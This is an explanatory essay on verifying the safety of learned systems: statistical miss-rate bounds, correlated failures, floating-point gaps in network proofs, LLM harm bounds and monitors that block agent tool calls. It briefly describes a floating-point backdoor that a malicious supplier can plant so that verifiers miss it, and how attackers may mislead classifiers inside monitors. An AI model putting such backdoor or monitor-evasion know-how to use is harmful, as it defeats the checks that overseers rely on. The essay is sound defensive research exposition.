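A camera with miss rate p passes n independent tests without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995. If the camera misses none of 2,995 obstacles, an engineer can state with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is at most 0.001. If it misses one, the same statement requires about 4,740 tests. Even a camera with a miss rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 tests without a miss. The tests must also be independent, and 2,995 video frames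 of one door amount to little more than a single test.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) use bounds of this kind as premises in a logic. If a tool fails k times in N trials, they take the Clopper-Pearson bound as its highest plausible failure rate. For k = 0, this is the bound calculated above.

In Lean, the safest way to use a miss-rate bound from testing is as a hypothesis. The theorem then states that for every m, if the miss rate is at most m, the crash probability over 100 steps is at most 10·m. The kernel checks the proof of this implication, and the value of m comes from the test. If a later test gives 0.0012, the crash bound becomes 0.012 and the proof doesn't change. Declaring "the miss rate is at most 0.001" as an axiom is riskier, because a false axiom may contradict some other fact in the model,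 and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

The confidence level describes the testing procedure, so it stays outside the theorem. It does not mean that a camera that has passed has a 0.95 probability of being good. If a factory makes only cameras with a miss rate of 0.002, about one in 400 passes, and the claim is false for every one of those. Retraining and retesting until a camera passes also weakens the procedure. If each version has a miss rate just above 0.001, 14 rounds give the developers a better than even chance of an undeserved certificate. Confidence also falls as premises are added, since two bounds, each with 95 percent confidence, hold jointly with only 90 percent confidence.

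A proof can give a plain probability if the program it covers includes the test. The program draws 2,995 test images, stops if the camera misses one, and otherwise sends the robot on a journey. A camera with a high miss rate rarely passes, and one with a low miss rate rarely causes a crash, so the probability that the camera passes and the robot then crashes is at most about 0.0012, whatever the miss rate. Error credits could express this bound. But it applies only before the test is run. Once a camera with a miss rate of 0.002 has passed, the robot crashes on about 2 percent of its journeys.

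All of this assumes that the test images and the warehouse images come from the same distribution. Suppose 5 percent of what the robot encounters is unlike anything in the test, such as glass doors, and the camera misses a tenth of it. The overall miss rate is then about 0.006, and the crash probability over 100 steps is 0.058. A proof can allow for a limited shift in distribution. If no kind of image is more than twice as common in the warehouse as in the test, the miss rate at most doubles, but no such factor exists for a kind of image that could not occur in the test.

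An adversary does more damage than a distribution shift. Someone who finds one poster that the camera always misses can hang it in every aisle. The miss rate is then 1 and the crash probability per step is 0.1, so a crash within 100 steps is almost certain. The 2,995 tests were accurate, but they measured the miss rate on randomly drawn images, and the adversary now chooses what the camera sees.

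### Failures that coincide

The robot's budget multiplies the two failure rates, 0.001 and 0.1, which assumes the failures are independent. Without independence, the rates imply only that both failures occur together with probability at most 0.001, the smaller rate. The bound per step is then ten times as high, and the union bound over 100 steps rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

Ordinary causes can account for much of that gap. Suppose the floor is wet a tenth of the time. The camera misses an obstacle with probability 0.0055 in the wet and 0.0005 in the dry, and the brake fails with probability 0.55 in the wet and 0.05 in the dry. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.1, so each part passes its own test. But the two fail together with probability 0.000325, and the robot crashes on about 3.2 percent of its journeys. An engineer could test the joint failure directly, but would need about 30,000 tests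 to show that it happens at most once in 10,000 steps, ten times as many as the camera alone needs.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues automate the worst-case calculation. For the robot, a step has four possible combinations of miss or no miss and failure or no failure. Their probabilities are unknown, but they must sum to 1 and agree with the two measured rates. Linear optimisation then finds the highest possible probability of "miss and failure", here 0.001. A journey of 100 steps has 200 facts to track, a possible miss and a possible failure at each step, and their roughly 10⁶⁰ combinations are too many to handle directly. They therefore keep only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. This makes the problem small enough to solve while an AI agent is running, and they prove that the result is never below the true worst case.

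An engineer can state what they know about the dependence between the failures. If the failures are negatively correlated, their joint probability cannot exceed the product of their individual probabilities, 0.0001. Knowing that they are positively correlated, which is more likely for a camera and a brake in the rain, doesn't lower the bound of 0.001.

### Predicates without a formula

Even a perfect calculation applies only to the predicates in the specification, and no formula over pixels defines "obstacle". In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) describe a related difficulty, the "embedding gap", in which no existing kind of prover is suited to the scaling lemma that links a network's numbers to physical quantities. Solvers for networks cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code, and a proof assistant would require writing out a property of perhaps tens of thousands of meaningless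 inputs. Vehicle lets engineers state the property in physical units and derives the scaled version.

Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind that changes by at most 1 per time step and a position sensor that is off by at most 0.25. The network sees the present reading x and the previous reading y, and must satisfy

```
if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25 then |network(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25
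```

The readings are scaled to between 0 and 1 before they reach the network, so the tool turns 3.25 metres into 0.90625. The property suffices because the car's next distance from the centre equals the change in the wind, minus twice the present sensor error, plus the previous sensor error, plus the quantity that the property keeps below 1.25. The size of that distance is therefore below 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3, which is the edge of the road.

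This proof has no slack, so if the sensor can be off by 0.3 instead of 0.25, the sum is 3.15 and the car may leave the road. The proof takes the sensor's stated error limit as given. If the sensor were a network reading camera images, the limit of 0.25 would itself need a proof, which would need a definition of where the road is in a picture. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method does not easily apply to vision or language, where correctness has no clear criterion, and they see statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors as complementing their method.

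One way round the missing formula is a neural predicate: the specification calls a second network, D, wherever it needs the word "obstacle". "The robot brakes whenever D reports an obstacle" is a precise statement that a verifier can work on. It says nothing about actual obstacles, though. If D is the robot's own camera network, the statement may be trivially true, because every obstacle that the camera misses is also one that D does not report. If D is a different network, the probability that the robot fails to brake for a real obstacle is at most the sum of two terms:

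```
P(D reports an obstacle, robot does not brake)
  + P(there is an obstacle, D does not report it)
```

A verifier may be able to bound the first. The second is another miss rate, measured against human labels, with the same confidence level and the same exposure to shift. A neural predicate is useful if D is much better than the camera, perhaps because D is too slow or expensive to install on the robot. But two networks trained on similar pictures may well make the same mistakes, such as missing a glass door.

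### A definition of harm, tried on one case

"Harm" is harder than "obstacle", since people disagree about it even when they know all the facts. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a definition using a causal model, a set of equations that give the value of each variable from its causes and so can be used to ask what would have happened otherwise. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model also contains a default utility, the normal level in that situation. An action x causes harm if some alternative x′ and some outcomes o and o′ satisfy all of these conditions:

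```
utility(o) < default utility
utility(o) < utility(o′)
doing x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′
```

Suppose a shelf is about to fall on a warehouse worker, who would step aside if a robot sounded its horn. The robot stands still, and the shelf injures the worker. An injury has utility 0.3 and no injury has utility 1. If the default utility is 1, standing still causes harm. If the default is 0.3, because the shelf would have hurt the worker in a warehouse without robots, standing still causes no harm, since the worker's utility is not below the default.

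Suppose the robot now pushes the worker clear, leaving a bruise with utility 0.8, and the default stays at 1. Pushing causes harm if the model includes sounding the horn among the robot's actions, because that would have avoided any injury. If the modeller left the horn out, the only alternative is standing still, which is worse, so pushing causes no harm.

The definition gives sensible answers in each version, but those answers depend on the default and the list of alternatives, which somebody has to choose. A proof that the robot causes harm with probability at most 0.01 therefore depends on both choices, and a developer could make a false claim true by lowering the default. ARIA compares the robot's action with doing nothing, so a robot that stands still can never cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe applying their definition in a complex world model as a challenge, "to put it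 mildly".

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even where the property is exact, rounding means that the proof may be about a slightly different network from the one that runs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They tested image classifiers using the verifier MIPVerify and five PyTorch implementations of the same layer, which run on ordinary processors and graphics chips. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify that small changes would not alter its classification. They then used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that came closest to altering it, and added random noise of about two parts in ten million to each pixel, a scale at which rounding errors move the scores unpredictably. For each of the five implementations, they found images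 that the deployed network misclassified although the verifier had ruled them out.

Such images lie at the edge of what the verifier accepts, so the robot is unlikely to meet one by accident. A margin also helps. The small speed network in the previous section has a proved maximum of 2 metres per second against a limit of 2.5, and rounding errors in such a small network will not exceed the difference. But a margin guarantees safety only if someone has bounded the rounding error and shown that the margin is larger, and a verifier that accepts any positive margin does not account for this error.

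*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a malicious supplier can make a network behave as differently as it likes in 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, whereas in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The output of a neuron that computes this sum therefore depends on the precision, and the paper uses such a neuron to trigger a backdoor. One digit classifier got 98.11 percent of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit.

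Other versions reacted to the order in which the computer adds numbers. On a graphics chip, one network was right 0.11 percent of the time when it processed images singly and 98.11 percent when it processed them in tens. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none reliably found the precision backdoor or the hardest of those based on order. (None of their test environments happened to trigger the latter.)

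If the deployed network always adds in the same order at the same precision, a verifier that copies that order and rounds its bounds outwards is sound. On parallel hardware the order can vary from run to run, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, avoids much of the problem.

Another approach is to verify the code instead of the formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs, and that the usual file formats for networks omit the details needed to rule out these differences. *TorchLean* (2026) uses one representation of a network in Lean for both running and verifying it, so that a proof about one version is not applied to another. The tool of Daggitt and colleagues stores a fingerprint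 of the network file so that the proof fails if anyone later retrains the network, but it still treats the network's arithmetic as exact.

### Guarantees for language models

Each of these conditions is harder to meet for a language model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a branch is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The program explores branches that the model's internal activations associate with harmful text, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. This sum is a lower bound on the true probability, even if the program explores the wrong branches.

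That makes it a sound lower bound, which can prove a model unsafe but not safe. The upper bounds come from sampling. For a prompt asking for the ingredients of an explosive, a small Llama model had a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful answer, and a 95 percent upper bound of 0.052. That upper bound corresponds to about 69 sampled answers, all harmless. About 3,700 harmless samples would lower it to 0.001 with little extra compute.

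The bound has two remaining limitations that more sampling would not remove. In this experiment, an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three acids, one of which is the acid in vinegar. A harmful answer that named none of them would not have counted. The bound also holds for only one prompt, while users choose their own, and some look for the prompt that produces the worst answer. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions over prompts, which would account for ordinary users but not for those looking for the worst answer.

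*BEAVER* (2025) aims to assess a model's whole distribution of outputs, including rare ones that sampling seldom reaches. It sets a tolerance, and verification has to check every sequence whose probability is above it. This is demanding for long answers, because even if the model assigned 90 percent probability to every token, any one answer of 128 tokens would have a probability of about one in 700,000. The approach should therefore work better for properties that the opening tokens determine than for properties that depend on a whole essay.

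### Guarantees for agents

Agents, which act through software tools, are in one respect easier. "The agent read the file" and "the user had logged in" are events that a computer records exactly, so nobody has to define them over text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests PCTL for such requirements, for example that the probability of access to data without prior authentication is below 0.01:

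```
P<0.01 [ ¬authenticated U accessed ]
```

Only one of the studies the survey covers, ProbGuard, treats safety probabilistically, using a Markov chain with statistical error bounds, and none checks PCTL formulas against a language model's plans. Outside that set, the survey mentions AgentGuard, which learns a Markov decision process from an agent's behaviour while it runs. The states are the weak point of any such chain, because an agent's next action can depend on everything it has read. A chain with a few dozen states therefore merges histories that lead to different behaviour. An update to the agent's underlying model may also change all the probabilities at once.

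Solko-Breslin and colleagues check an agent's actions without modeling the agent itself. A monitor intercepts each tool call, computes the highest possible probability that the call would break a policy, and blocks the call if that probability exceeds a limit. For example, an agent tries to send an outside service text that draws on two messages, to which a classifier assigns probabilities 0.45 and 0.25 of being confidential. A monitor that checks each message separately against a threshold of 0.5 lets both through. The probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent and can be as high as 0.70 if they are not, so a monitor that combines them blocks the call.

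An attacker can exploit the classifier. Solko-Breslin and colleagues have to assume that tool failures do not depend on what an attacker does, either because the tools only see trusted inputs or because they resist manipulation. They leave it to others to defend this assumption. It is a strong assumption, because much of the danger to agents comes from documents written to mislead them, and a detector's failure rate on ordinary documents does not indicate its failure rate on those.

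### From intentions to specifications

If the agent writes code, the missing predicate is the user's intention. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. AI systems can now propose formal specifications for such requests, but only the user can confirm that they match the intention.

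Part of the check can still be automatic. A specification should accept examples that the user has confirmed and reject the same examples after a program has altered their outputs. One specification for "the elements common to two lists" required every element of the result to occur in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but an automatic check found that the empty list satisfies it for any inputs. In another system, TiCoder, the user answers yes or no to examples for which candidate programs give different outputs. Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent.

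The robot's requirement has the same fault as the one for common elements. A robot that never moves satisfies "at most 0.01", so the specification also needs a minimum number of deliveries. Altered examples would expose this gap quickly, but they are less useful for choosing the limit itself, because a single journey that ends in a crash does not contradict a limit of one in a hundred. Users and regulators have to decide directly whether the limit should be 0.01 or 0.001.

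### Monitors, backups and system-level specifications

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI answer most of these obstacles by proposing to design the system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the learned part. Specifying the whole system, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, removes the term "obstacle" from the specification, but the calculation must still include the learned part's miss rate unless something else can prevent the crash.

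A run-time monitor might stop the robot when an image is unlike those in the test set. In the example with 5 percent unfamiliar images, a monitor that catches nine out of ten of them cuts the miss rate from about 0.006 to 0.00145, and the crash probability from 0.058 to 0.014. This assumes that the monitor does as well on the unfamiliar images that the camera misses as on the rest. The monitor and the camera each miss one in ten unfamiliar images, so in the worst case they miss the same ones and the monitor doesn't reduce the crash probability at all. The problem of dependence therefore arises again, this time between the monitor's failures and the camera's.

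A backup controller is the stronger answer if it does not rely on learning. If a distance sensor and a hand-written rule can stop the robot, and together fail on at most one step in 10,000 whatever the camera does, then the requirement of 0.01 holds even for a camera that misses everything. Model checking can prove this by treating the camera's output as a choice and taking the worst policy. The robot's present backup fails one time in ten, which is far too often. A second sensor's failures are also not necessarily independent of the camera's, since a laser scanner can miss a glass door too.

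ARIA's 2026 thesis describes systems in which one certificate covers the main controller, the monitor and the backup. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the backup should have a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings, because it takes over when the main model has proved wrong. The backup also needs a safe state to move to. Switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would not make it safe.

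The strength of the reply depends on whether the system has a safe fallback state. A warehouse robot can stop. An agent's monitor can refuse a tool call and return the reason to the agent, though some tasks will go unfinished. A chatbot asked about chest pains has no equivalent, because refusing to answer can also do harm, and a monitor would need a definition of harm to detect when it does.
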